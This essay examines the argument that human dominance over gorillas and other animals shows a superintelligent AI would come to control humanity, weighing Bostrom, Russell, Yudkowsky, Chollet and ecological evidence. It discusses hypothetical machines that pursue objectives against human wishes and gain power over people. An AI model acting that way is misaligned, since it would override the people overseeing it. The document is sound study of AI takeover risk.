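# Human dominance over other species as an analogy for superintelligent AI

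## The argument from human dominance over other species

Whether gorillas survive the next century depends far more on what people do about forests, mines, poaching and national parks than on what gorillas do, even though gorillas are much stronger than people. The usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer that if somebody builds a machine more intelligent than people, the fate of people will depend on the machine. This is the dominance argument. It matters to the debate over AI because nobody can yet observe such a machine, and the rise of humans is the nearest thing to a precedent.

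In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Humans control the fate of other species, and no other species controls the fate of humans.
2. Humans have this control because of their general intelligence.
3. The relation between intelligence and power continues above the human level, so that a much more intelligent agent would stand to humans as humans stand to other animals.
4. A superintelligence would therefore control the fate of humans.

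In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gives the definitions that most later writers start from. He defines general intelligence as common sense together with "an effective ability to learn, reason, and plan" across a wide range of domains. The chess program Deep Fritz lacks it because it is good only at chess. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions concern thinking and don't mention power, so premises 2 and 3 have to provide the link between the two.

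### From a modest advantage to control

Bostrom writes that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and a "modest advantage in general intelligence" led them to develop language, technology and complex social organisation. The advantage compounded because each generation built on what earlier ones had achieved. He argues that a machine that surpassed humans in general intelligence "could become very powerful", and that the fate of humanity would then depend on its actions, as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. He adds, however, that humans get to build the machine.

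His opening chapter describes how humans became dominant. Human ancestors acquired upright posture, opposable thumbs and some fairly minor changes in the size and organisation of the brain. The brain changes, which he treats as crucial, let people think abstractly, communicate complicated ideas and accumulate information over generations far better than any other species. Better techniques let them leave the rainforest and the savanna. Farming later raised both the population and its density. More people had more ideas, and in dense settlements ideas spread faster and some people could specialise. By his figures, it took about a million years in early prehistory for productive capacity to grow enough to feed another million people at subsistence level. The same growth took two centuries by 5000 BC and takes the modern world economy ninety minutes.

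In this account, a small difference in brains produces an enormous difference in power, mostly through compounding. The last part of the acceleration, from two centuries to ninety minutes, happened among people whose brains were much like those of the first farmers. Bostrom (2009) nevertheless credits the brain with the whole sequence in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book. He writes that every invention and theory has had to pass through the human intellect, and that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. This is a much stronger claim than that brains came first. Better brains should speed up development if brain power sets the pace, but they might not if something else does.

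The publisher's description of the book extends the argument to machines in a way that is easier to defend than the preface's version. According to Oxford University Press, machines could gain the kind of power over people that people have over animals if they outdid human thinking by a similar margin. A machine that was only a little better than people at thinking would not meet this condition, so human dominance over other species would not be evidence about how powerful it could become.

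Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the worry its popular name, the "gorilla problem", in *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019). The problem is whether people can keep power over machines more intelligent than they are. Russell is as confident as Bostrom that human power comes from intelligence: "Everything civilization has to offer is the product of our intelligence". He expects an attempt to stop building such machines to fail, for two reasons. He puts the economic value of human-level AI in the thousands of trillions of dollars, and he argues that because progress happens on whiteboards all over the world, no one knows in advance which equations to ban.

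Russell argues that better AI might be a bad thing because people could give a machine an objective that leaves out something they care about, and the machine would pursue it anyway. Where its goal conflicts with a human one, "the machine gets what it wants and you don't". The gorilla comparison is therefore only part of his book's argument. It gives a reason to expect the machine to prevail, but the reason to expect people to regret this comes from his account of goals.

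Russell's definition of intelligence creates a difficulty. He calls humans intelligent "to the extent that our actions can be expected to achieve our objectives", and defines machine intelligence the same way. This makes it close to a truism that the more intelligent party gets its way, whereas on Bostrom's definition, which is about learning, reasoning and planning, it is a factual claim that could turn out false. The problem arises when someone uses Bostrom's sense to show that machines will overtake humans, because they reason so well, and then Russell's sense to show that the machines will win. Russell makes this shift in a World Economic Forum podcast when he says that systems more capable than humans along all relevant dimensions of the intellect "would be, in a real sense, more powerful than human beings". David Leslie, who reviewed Russell's book for *Nature*, called its account of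 intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent" and was not persuaded that a second intelligent species would ever arrive.

### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the chimpanzee

In 2017 François Chollet, the author of the deep-learning library Keras, argued against premise 2 in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit he co-founded. The reply quotes Chollet at length and is the fullest defence of the comparison with apes from that period.

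Chollet argued that human intelligence is "contained not in our brain but in our civilization". He pointed to children who grew up in the wild and could not learn language afterwards. A gifted person 10,000 years ago, he wrote, would have known one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never have learned to read. People with exceptional IQs today do not take over the world, or even solve its major outstanding problems. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

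Anthropologists call the stock of knowledge that Chollet had in mind cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. A related view, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, holds that humans differ from other apes mainly in their skills for learning from others, and owe their wider abilities to what they learn that way. Someone who accepts this hypothesis can still attribute human dominance to a mental ability, but that ability would be mostly a talent for learning what other people already know.

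Yudkowsky replied to Chollet mainly by comparing humans with chimpanzees. When Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower with almost supernatural effects, Yudkowsky called this a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human. He argued that the absence of world-conquering geniuses proves little, because all humans share nearly the same brain design, and the narrow range among them doesn't limit what other designs could do. By the same reasoning, one could conclude that no human can walk on the Moon because the smartest chimpanzees build no rockets. When Chollet said that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment and a culture, Yudkowsky agreed, but said that this was also true of chimpanzees and "didn't stop humans from being much smarter than chimps".

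This rebuttal succeeds. Chollet argued that no mind can be vastly more capable than ours because every mind depends on its surroundings, and the human case shows that this inference is invalid. Yudkowsky also had a good answer to the point about feral children. A species evolves to rely on whatever is always present. The visual cortex develops badly without light in childhood, but that does not mean the light contains the knowledge of how to see. Similarly, a child's need for human company does not show how much of the child's later ability came from that company.

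The comparison with chimpanzees cannot show that individual brains explain the gap between the two species. Yudkowsky wrote that a person in 1517 who was shown the design of an air conditioner could not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how a gas's pressure relates to its temperature. He presents the gap between humans and chimpanzees as similar but much larger. But people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as people in 2017, and accumulated knowledge accounts for the whole difference between them. His example therefore fits Chollet's thesis at least as well as his own.

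Yudkowsky's evidence from games is better. Human players had built up the art of Go over many generations, and no lone beginner could reinvent it. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of it after three days of playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. A single system had overtaken a cumulative culture without drawing on it. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can easily practice by playing itself, which is not true of medicine or war. Yudkowsky allowed that someone might draw a line between Go and such fields, but he saw no sharp one. He also cited Garry Kasparov's win over thousands of opponents, who coordinated online under four chess masters, as a sign that human brains combine poorly. Kasparov had learned from the same chess tradition as his opponents, so the game bears on the value of numbers, not the value of culture.

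Chollet had a more radical objection too, which was that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems, and inferred that a human is specialised in being human just as an octopus is specialised in being an octopus. Yudkowsky answered with coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 does well only with a coin of exactly that bias. Laplace's rule of succession is more flexible. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives the next flip this probability of heads:

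$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule puts the probability of tails at 1/6, and given enough flips its estimate approaches the bias of any coin. But if the coin keeps coming up heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on one third for heads, while a person spots the pattern and predicts each flip with near certainty. Solomonoff induction would find patterns that people miss. It is an idealised method, which no real computer could run, that covers every sequence a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

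The theorem is true but irrelevant here, because it averages over all possible worlds, including those without patterns. In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others. Yudkowsky won this part of the exchange, and his point partly supports premise 3, since humans are not at the top of the scale of generality. It leaves open how much more power a more general intelligence would have, and how general an intelligence anyone could build.

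The underlying disagreement between Chollet and Yudkowsky is about how much the environment limits intelligence, which neither had measured. Chollet wrote that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster while their laboratories stayed as they were, progress might speed up fiftyfold.

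### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their conclusion is much stronger than Bostrom's "could become very powerful". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it, with consequences that threaten humanity's survival. The book begins with the dominance argument. Its opening chapter, "Humanity's Special Power", covers what intelligence is, whether machines could exceed humans in it, and whether there is a practical limit to how smart anything can get, according to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*. A favourable *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong summarises the first step as "Intelligence Lets You Do All The Things".

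The definitions have changed since Bostrom. Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world". Another LessWrong review, *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider*, reports the resulting definition of superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes every person at nearly all kinds of predicting and steering. Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that this "smuggles their conclusion into the definition of intelligence itself".

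The objection is partly right. If intelligence is defined to include steering the world, then a superintelligence steers the world by definition, and the comparison with gorillas adds no evidence. Authors may define the term this way, but the disputed claim is then the assumption that a machine that excels at prediction and reasoning will also excel at steering, and the human precedent is relevant evidence on that point. Jakub Kraus (2025) treats the book's larger case as open in his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

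Russell was still using the gorilla comparison in December 2025, when he discussed it on a popular podcast (The Diary Of CEO, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, 2025). Edoardo Campanella (2024), writing for Project Syndicate, raises a similar worry based on culture. He attributes human supremacy to language, symbols and stories, and expects the human monopoly to end when AI builds a culture of its own. Someone who agrees with Chollet about the source of human power could accept Campanella's argument without changing their view of brains.

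### Three conclusions that need different support

People who cite human dominance over gorillas may be arguing that AI could be very powerful, that it would be powerful in every domain, or that it would gain power quickly. The human case most directly supports the first claim. Humans came to hold enormous power over their close relatives, which is enough reason to take a similar outcome with machines seriously.

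Superintelligence is broad by definition, but the machines people actually build may not fit that definition. Bostrom expects early AIs to have strengths and weaknesses very different from those of humans, and he allows for narrower cases, such as an "engineering superintelligence" that far outperforms people in engineering alone. An AI also may not need to surpass humans at everything to have power over them, since humans control the fate of gorillas despite being physically weaker.

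The claim that AI would become superintelligent quickly needs a separate premise, which the philosopher David Thorstad sets out as the singularity hypothesis. It holds that artificial agents will become able to improve their own intelligence, and that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than that of their makers. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom described a scenario in which this takes weeks or hours. Someone could reject that timetable and still believe that a superintelligence would be in charge once it existed.

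### One dominant species

Premise 2 is the weakest point of the argument. Humans differ from other apes in their brains, language, accumulated culture, numbers and hands. Because there is only one dominant species, we cannot determine from that single case how much each of these differences contributed to its dominance.

The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects to generalizing from one case, saying "surely we want to do better than a sample size of 1". Its author suspects that a qualitative divide separates humans from other animals, and regards it as an open question whether another lies between humans and future AI. Commenters attribute human dominance to the transmission of knowledge, large-scale cooperation, weapons, shelter and stored food, and luck. Every one of these explanations fits the single case, which makes it hard to choose between them. One commenter argues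 that a species either accumulates culture or does not, so AI could never be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, and its only advantage would be speed. If that is correct, premise 3 fails even though humans did become dominant by being cleverer.

Bostrom could answer that better brains produced the language, technology and social organisation. That may well be historically true, but it does not settle what more brain power would do now, because increasing the cause that started a process need not increase its effect. Hands are also hard to fit into this account. No known species has had human-like brains without hands, so we cannot tell whether such brains would have been enough on their own.

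Separating the causes requires cases in which one varies while the others stay roughly fixed. Comparing animals that differ in intelligence but have little cumulative culture can show whether greater intelligence brings control without such culture. Giving apes and small children the same tests can show whether the human advantage begins in reasoning or in learning from others. European explorers stranded where local people lived comfortably had ordinary human brains but lacked the local knowledge. Populations that lost contact with their neighbours, or that met invaders with better weapons, differed from other humans far more in numbers and technique than in brains. The disappearance of large animals as humans spread is evidence of what people without writing, cities or metal could do to other species.

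None of these is a controlled experiment. Stranded explorers lack the local culture but still have their own. If more intelligent animals turn out not to dominate less intelligent ones, a defender of the argument can reply that intelligence brings dominance only once it nears the human level.

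## What humans control and what they do not

The first premise of the dominance argument, that humans control the fate of other species, is close to true of gorillas but much less true of rats and mosquitoes. In November 2026, ranchers in Texas were fighting a parasitic fly that the United States had eliminated sixty years earlier. The premise is hard to assess partly because "control" can mean destroying a species unintentionally, removing one on purpose, or steering one in detail, and humans have these powers over different kinds of animals.

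### Gorillas

There are two species of gorilla, western and eastern, each with two subspecies. Western lowland gorillas number in the hundreds of thousands, while there are only a few hundred Cross River gorillas, which live on the border between Nigeria and Cameroon. The eastern subspecies, Grauer's gorilla and the mountain gorilla, make a more useful comparison because they live near each other and their numbers have moved in opposite directions.

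Fewer than 7,000 Grauer's gorillas remain, all in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, after a decline of roughly 60% in about 20 years. These figures come from Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), which announced an expert assessment for the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). They are consistent with the estimate of 16,900 for the mid-1990s that New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) reported. Mountain gorillas fell below 620 in the 1980s but now number more than 1,000. The usual figure of 1,063 comes from censuses in 2015 and 2018, but a Ugandan wildlife official quoted in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026) says preliminary data from a new census show further growth.

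Poaching, habitat loss and armed conflict caused the decline of Grauer's gorilla, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Wieder mehr Berggorillas* (2026). The IUCN's experts also list mining, farming and disease among the threats to eastern gorillas. Farmers wanted fields, miners wanted ore, and armed groups wanted territory. Hardly any of the harm came from people who wanted to eliminate gorillas. Even poachers, who killed gorillas deliberately, would not benefit from their extinction if they lived off them.

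Ebola killed large numbers of gorillas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo in the 1990s and 2000s, which nobody chose or managed to prevent. In 2026 a human outbreak also put the eastern gorillas at risk. *A park famed for rare gorillas gears up to fight Ebola* (Emanuel, 2026) reported that rangers were setting up checkpoints to screen visitors for the virus in Virunga National Park, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which is home to about a third of all mountain gorillas. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported 6,757 confirmed human cases and 3,267 deaths in the country by 7 September. The virus has no intelligence and is far from controlling the fate of humanity, but it killed almost half the people with confirmed infections.

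The mountain gorillas recovered because of human decisions. Governments enforced the law in the parks, vets treated the animals, and nearby communities received a share of the money that tourists pay to see the gorillas. The gorillas' part was to breed, which they do slowly. A female has her first infant at about ten and then roughly one every four years, according to the head of the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund in National Geographic's *Gorilles des montagnes*. The IUCN's experts concluded that past conservation had left Grauer's gorillas significantly better off than they would probably have been without it, that their numbers would likely drop quickly if it ended, and that the mountain gorillas could lose their recent gains just as fast.

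The fate of gorillas depends on what people do, but people don't entirely decide it. It is mostly the outcome of people pursuing different aims, and often of people fighting each other. Plenty of people wanted Grauer's gorillas to survive, and some spent their careers on it, but the population still fell by more than half. Conservationists could not end the fighting in eastern Congo or close the mines. Numbers held fairly steady in a few places where they and local communities could work effectively, such as the Oku Community Reserve and the Nkuba Conservation Area.

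### Mammals by weight

Gorillas could be an unlucky exception, so it helps to look at all mammals. *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (Our World in Data, 2025) presents estimates that humans make up 36% of the total weight of the world's mammals, livestock and pets 59%, and all wild mammals on land and at sea 5%. The total is about 1.1 billion tonnes.

Most of this imbalance is recent. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850 and weigh about 60 million now. Pinnock (2025) reports from the same research, in *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals*, that the total weight of humans grew from around 50 million tonnes to 420 million over the same period, and that of domesticated mammals grew fivefold. In 1850 African elephants alone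 weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do today.

Roughly two thirds of the lost weight was at sea, where marine mammals fell from 130 million tonnes to 40 million. Whalers caused most of that decline, using inventions such as the exploding harpoon. They killed whales on purpose but did not want to run out of them. Some whale populations have partly recovered since a ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986, much as mountain gorillas did under protection.

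The historical figures are rough. The researchers had past population estimates for only 37 large species of land mammal, out of about 6,400 known mammal species, and assumed that the weight of smaller animals had stayed constant, so they may have understated the decline. Estimates of how much wild mammals weighed before humans spread are even weaker, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes media and advocacy groups for largely ignoring this. The present-day shares are more reliable. Our World in Data acknowledges that the wild share might be off by a few percentage points but says it is certainly far below 10%.

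Weight is an imperfect measure of control. Cattle make up 38% of mammal biomass, slightly more than humans. The biomass figures are evidence of human dominance only because people decide how many cattle there are, while cattle have no comparable control over people. The figures cover only mammals, which are a tiny fraction of all species. A species' population can also fall sharply without the species going extinct. *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, counts slightly under 700 vertebrate species that have gone extinct, or extinct in the wild, in the last 520 years, although many small invertebrates probably vanished before anyone recorded them.

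### Species that people have tried to remove

People have had fewer successes when they have tried to eliminate a species. The clearest are against two viruses, both eradicated through vaccination. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and the eradication of rinderpest, a deadly disease of cattle, followed in 2011. Both viruses had weaknesses that made this possible. Smallpox infected only humans, so it could not survive once vaccination stopped it from spreading between people. Rinderpest also infected wild animals such as buffalo, but animals that recovered stopped carrying it, and one vaccine worked against every strain.

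The most impressive campaign against an animal was the one against the New World screwworm, a fly that lays its eggs in open wounds. Its larvae feed on living flesh, and an untreated infestation can kill the host. Workers rear screwworms in enormous numbers, sterilize them with radiation, and release them over the infested area, where they can still mate. A female normally mates only once, and if her mate is sterile, her eggs don't hatch. The released males find the wild females themselves, which no team of people could do.

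A simple model shows why this can drive a population all the way to zero. Let *N* be the number of wild flies and *S* the number of sterile flies that workers release in each generation, and suppose that the wild population would multiply by *R* per generation if people left it alone. If sterile males compete for females as well as wild ones do, a fraction *N*/(*N* + *S*) of the wild females find a fertile mate, so the next generation is

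$$N_{\text{next}} = R\,N\,\frac{N}{N+S}$$

The population shrinks whenever *S* is greater than (*R* − 1)*N*. If nine million sterile flies are released in each generation among a million wild flies that would otherwise multiply fivefold, the wild population falls to 500,000, then to about 132,000, about 9,500 and about 50, and then dies out. A steady release of sterile flies becomes more efficient as the target gets rarer, unlike poisons and traps, which usually become less efficient. But if the wild population gets large enough that *S* is less than (*R* − 1)*N*, it grows, and the same number of sterile flies achieves less in every generation.

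The United States eradicated the screwworm in 1966, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). The campaign then moved south through Mexico and Central America to Panama, where the participating countries maintained a biological barrier to keep the fly from spreading north again. The barrier mostly worked for decades. Officials dealt with an outbreak in the Florida Keys by 2017, and The Fence Post's *HHS and USDA confirm singular traveler-associated new world screwworm case* (2025) noted that no American animal had tested positive since.

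By then the fly was already returning. Cases surged in Panama in 2023, and the fly spread through Central America into Mexico. FOX 7 Austin's *U.S. New World Screwworm cases rise to 20 as Texas outbreak expands* (2026) reports more than 29,000 cases in Mexico since November 2024. On 3 June 2026 the fly turned up in a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas. Detections fell sharply in August and September, but by 1 November KEDT's *New World screwworm cases surge to 79* (2026) was reporting a renewed rise and the first case in Arizona. By 29 November officials had confirmed 191 infestations in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona since June, 104 of them in November. They were releasing sterile flies again, and the US government says it plans to push the screwworm back to eastern Panama.

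The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization attributes the fly's return to increased animal movement, illegal livestock trade, environmental pressures and gaps in surveillance and response. Much of this is people's failure to keep up a demanding programme across many countries, not the result of any intelligence in the fly. But control that lapses when people stop paying attention is weaker than "dominance" suggests, especially when a surviving population in South America can recolonise the areas to the north.

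People have had even less success against mosquitoes and rats. In the mid-twentieth century, health services cleared *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that carries yellow fever and dengue, from much of Latin America, but it returned after the campaigns lapsed. Conservationists have removed rats from many islands, where the sea keeps new ones out, but rats still live in most of the world's large cities. Mosquitoes also evolved resistance to DDT, and rats to warfarin. Resistance spread without any rat having to understand the poison, because a few already carried genes that helped them survive it and their descendants replaced the dead within a few years.

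People have never tried as hard as they could to eliminate mosquitoes. A government that cared about nothing else could drain every wetland and spray every town, and genetic methods may make the job cheaper. The survival of mosquitoes is evidence that eliminating them takes more money and effort than people have been willing to spend, not that it is impossible. Still, people have long wanted to be rid of malaria and yellow fever, and a large advantage in intelligence has not made it easy.

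### Which power the argument needs

Unintended destruction most harms large, slow-breeding animals, such as gorillas, whales and elephants, because they cannot quickly replace the ones that people kill. The large animals that died out as prehistoric humans spread may be further examples. Small, fast-breeding animals are at less risk on average, though an insect found in only one patch of forest can die out if that patch is destroyed. Some small animals benefit from human activity, such as rats in cities and the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, which breeds in water tanks and discarded tyres.

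Size and breeding rate matter for deliberate removal too. There are just over a thousand mountain gorillas, in two well-known areas, and a government that wanted to exterminate them could probably do it in a few years. People have removed small, fast-breeding species mainly where they found a particular weakness, such as smallpox's dependence on human hosts or the fact that female screwworms usually mate only once. If any population survives elsewhere, people also have to keep working indefinitely to keep the species from returning.

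Detailed control depends much less on size. Farmers decide which cattle mate, what they eat, where they live and when they die. *A survey of the transmission of infectious diseases/infections*, a veterinary review, reports that breeders have created about 700 breeds of cattle. Breeders have similar power over chickens and laboratory mice, and workers in a sterile-fly factory have it over the screwworms they raise, even while wild screwworms spread across Texas. People can confine all these animals and control their breeding, which is true of a few dozen animal species out of more than a million. Wild gorillas are not among them, since rangers can protect a gorilla but do not choose its mate.

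Bostrom concludes that the fate of humanity would depend on a superintelligence. For that to be true, the superintelligence would only need the power to destroy humanity, whether or not it meant to. Russell worries about a machine whose objective leaves out something people care about. Such a machine would be like a miner who ruins a forest to get ore. Like gorillas, humans are large and slow to breed, so the survival of rats and mosquitoes is not much comfort. Human dominance over animals is much weaker support for the claim that a superintelligence would arrange human affairs in detail, exactly as it wished, because people have that kind of power only over animals they already hold captive.

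Accidental destruction doesn't require intelligence, though, so it is limited evidence of what intelligence can do. Rats that came ashore from ships have wiped out birds on many islands, and a fungus has driven dozens of frog species to extinction. Humans have done this kind of damage to far more kinds of animal, in far more places, and their technology explains much of that reach. The sterile-fly campaign and cattle breeding depend much more clearly on foresight and planning, but people have achieved that kind of control over comparatively few species.

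## Whether more intelligent animals dominate less intelligent ones

If intelligence brings power in general, more intelligent animals should have some power over less intelligent ones that live beside them. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* finds no such pattern. Chimpanzees live alongside leopards and, in places, lions. They are almost certainly more intelligent than either cat, but the cats still kill them fairly often. The post's author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general tendency for more intelligent animals to be safe from less intelligent ones, wipe out the ones that threaten them, or control the local ecosystem.

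Chimpanzees and leopards have broadly similar body weights, but a chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams, nearly three times as much as a leopard's, which weighs about 140. A human brain weighs about 1,350 grams, a little over three times as much as a chimpanzee's. The proportional increases are similar, but only the one from chimpanzee to human came with control over other species. Brain weight is a crude measure of intelligence, but anyone who attributes human power to brain size has to explain why the increase from leopard to chimpanzee brought so little power.

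Chimpanzees have some power over other animals. Groups of them mob leopards, and at Ngogo in Uganda they hunted red colobus monkeys so heavily that the local population fell sharply. But cats and stoats, which have much smaller brains, have done at least as much damage to birds on islands.

### Survival in unfamiliar places

Comparing many species gives better evidence than comparing one pair. People have released mammals far outside their native ranges for centuries, creating a rough natural experiment on whether larger brains help a species establish itself. Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008) compiled a global database of these releases for *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*. The animals established a lasting population in 343 of 446 cases (77%).

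Species with larger brains for their body size succeeded more often. The researchers measured relative brain size as the difference, on a logarithmic scale, between a species' actual brain size and the size expected for its body mass within its taxonomic order. The coefficient on this measure was 1.94 (standard error 0.64) in a model that also included the number of animals released and the range of habitats the species uses. If the logarithms are to base 10, doubling a species' relative brain size multiplies its odds of success by about 1.8, which would raise a 77% chance to roughly 86%. If they are natural logarithms, the chance would rise to roughly 93%. Either effect is large enough to matter, though the standard error leaves its size quite uncertain.

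The result also holds beyond mammals. An earlier analysis of 645 introductions of 195 bird species found that larger-brained birds did better, and *Smart Moves*, a study of amphibians and reptiles, found the same in six of seven regions of the world. In the seventh, Australasia, smaller-brained species did better, perhaps because a large brain uses a lot of energy, which is a disadvantage where food is scarce.

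These studies are the best evidence that intelligence helps animals cope with conditions they did not evolve for. Sol and colleagues attribute the advantage to flexible behaviour, such as finding new foods and avoiding unfamiliar predators. But they counted an introduction as a success if the population merely persisted, and deer can survive in a new country without gaining control of anything there.

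The result also depends on how intelligence is measured. Absolute brain mass had no detectable effect on success, but Deaner and colleagues found in 2007 that absolute brain size predicts cognitive ability better than relative size does in non-human primates. If the same were true of all mammals, the better measure of intelligence would be the one that did not predict success. I would not make too much of this, because absolute brain mass varies mostly with body size across very different kinds of mammal.

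### Large brains and extinction

Among mammals alive today, larger brains are often associated with a higher risk of extinction. Eric Abelson compared the relative brain sizes of several hundred species with their status on the IUCN's list of threatened species, according to Stanford News' *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*. Species with larger brains for their size were more likely to be endangered, and small mammals with large brains fared worst. *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* also found that larger brain mass strongly predicted risk, including the risk from hunting. However, in *Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation*, threatened species had larger brains among large-bodied marsupials but smaller brains among small-bodied ones.

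Slow breeding, rather than intelligence itself, can put an intelligent species in more danger than a less intelligent one that breeds faster, even if intelligence helps every individual. Large brains take a long time to grow, so species that have them tend to have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and bear fewer at a time. Their populations therefore recover slowly. If hunters kill 5% of a population every year, they will eventually wipe out a species that can grow by only 3% a year, but they will barely affect one that can double.

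Gonzalez-Voyer, Gonzalez-Suarez and colleagues (*Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, 2016) used path analysis on 474 species to estimate how much of brain size's effect on extinction risk is direct and how much comes through other traits. Larger brains raised the risk through longer gestation, later weaning and smaller litters. The researchers found no direct effect across mammals as a whole, though in primates larger brains were also directly linked to higher risk. So slow breeding explains most of the added risk for big-brained mammals, but there is no sign that their intelligence protects them from people.

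The long pregnancies that come with large brains have no equivalent in AI, because a program can be copied quickly. Endangered species of intelligent mammals are therefore poor evidence that an intelligent machine would be weak.

Larger brains seem to have helped during an earlier wave of extinctions. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. They estimated brain size from the volume of the skull cavity. The survivors' brains were larger than those of extinct species of similar body size, but how much larger depends on the statistical correction:

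| Comparison | How much larger survivors' brains were |
|---|---|
| Adjusted for body mass only | 83% |
| Also adjusted for taxonomic order | 53% |
| Adjusted for body mass and evolutionary relationships | 14% |

The 14% figure is the most relevant to intelligence because it is corrected for relatedness between species. Related species resemble each other in many ways besides brain size, so when a whole group of small-brained animals disappears, their brains may not be the reason. Giant sloths, giant relatives of armadillos and giant marsupials all had small brains, but they also lived mainly in South America and Australia, where animals had no experience of human hunters. The correction removes much of this problem, though probably not all of it.

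Even a 14% difference in brain size could matter. In the first model Dembitzer and colleagues used to predict extinction, a species' odds of dying out were a little over half those of another species with the same body mass and a brain that much smaller. Body mass was still the most important factor. By the researchers' measure, it explained 81% of the variation in which species died out, and adding brain size raised this to 84%. They also argue that slow breeding cannot have outweighed the benefits of large brains, since the larger-brained species were the ones that survived.

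Abelson later studied 224 living and extinct carnivores and found that larger brains lowered the odds of extinction, except in the largest tenth of species. In UT Austin's *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores*, he contrasts the present with the past 40 million years, when extinctions were rare and a big brain was an advantage. The mammals that Dembitzer and colleagues studied complicate this contrast, because many of them faced both human hunters and a rapidly changing climate. Large brains may have helped animals avoid hunters with spears but may not help them survive deforestation.

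### Ants, snakes and dingoes

Some animals have great ecological power with very little individual intelligence. Leafcutter ants grow fungus for food in nests of millions, although no ant understands the whole operation. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests that ants' cooperation would look very impressive if there were no humans to compare them with. The brown tree snake, accidentally brought to Guam around the 1940s, wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. Birds are not less intelligent than snakes, but these birds had evolved without a predator that climbed to their nests at night, so the snake did not need to outwit them.

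Dingoes may be an example of a more intelligent animal outcompeting less intelligent ones. Dembitzer and colleagues mention a hypothesis that dingoes displaced thylacines and Tasmanian devils on mainland Australia partly because dingoes have larger brains. But dingoes also hunt in packs, and the climate and the human population may have been changing at the same time, so larger brains are only one possible explanation.

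All of these animals have a far narrower range of powers than humans. For example, a snake species can wipe out the birds on an island, but it cannot decide to protect them.

### When better reasoning loses a contest

Another commenter on the post objects that writers on AI safety often compare conflict to chess or Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss and the better player wins. In many real conflicts, both sides can lose. The commenter's example is the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price developed in the 1970s to explain why animals often settle disputes without a serious fight.

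Suppose two equally strong animals want a prize worth 2, and an injury costs 4. Each animal can fight or yield. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize or being injured, so each gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. If only one fights, it takes the whole prize. If neither fights, each gets 1 on average. The payoffs to the first animal are:

| | Opponent fights | Opponent yields |
|---|---:|---:|
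| Animal fights | −1 | 2 |
| Animal yields | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction *p* of the population fights, the average payoffs are

$$E(\text{fight}) = -p + 2(1-p) = 2-3p, \qquad E(\text{yield}) = 1-p$$

Fighting and yielding do equally well when half the population fights (*p* = 1/2). When more than half fights, yielding does better and fighters become rarer, and when less than half fights, the reverse happens. Evolution therefore keeps both types in the population.

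Intelligence can even be a handicap here. An animal that knows its opponent will fight does best by yielding, because yielding scores 0 and fighting scores −1. An opponent too simple to do anything but fight then takes the whole prize. The commenter compares this to the game of chicken, in which a driver who visibly cannot swerve beats a rational one, and to Cold War arguments for making nuclear retaliation automatic.

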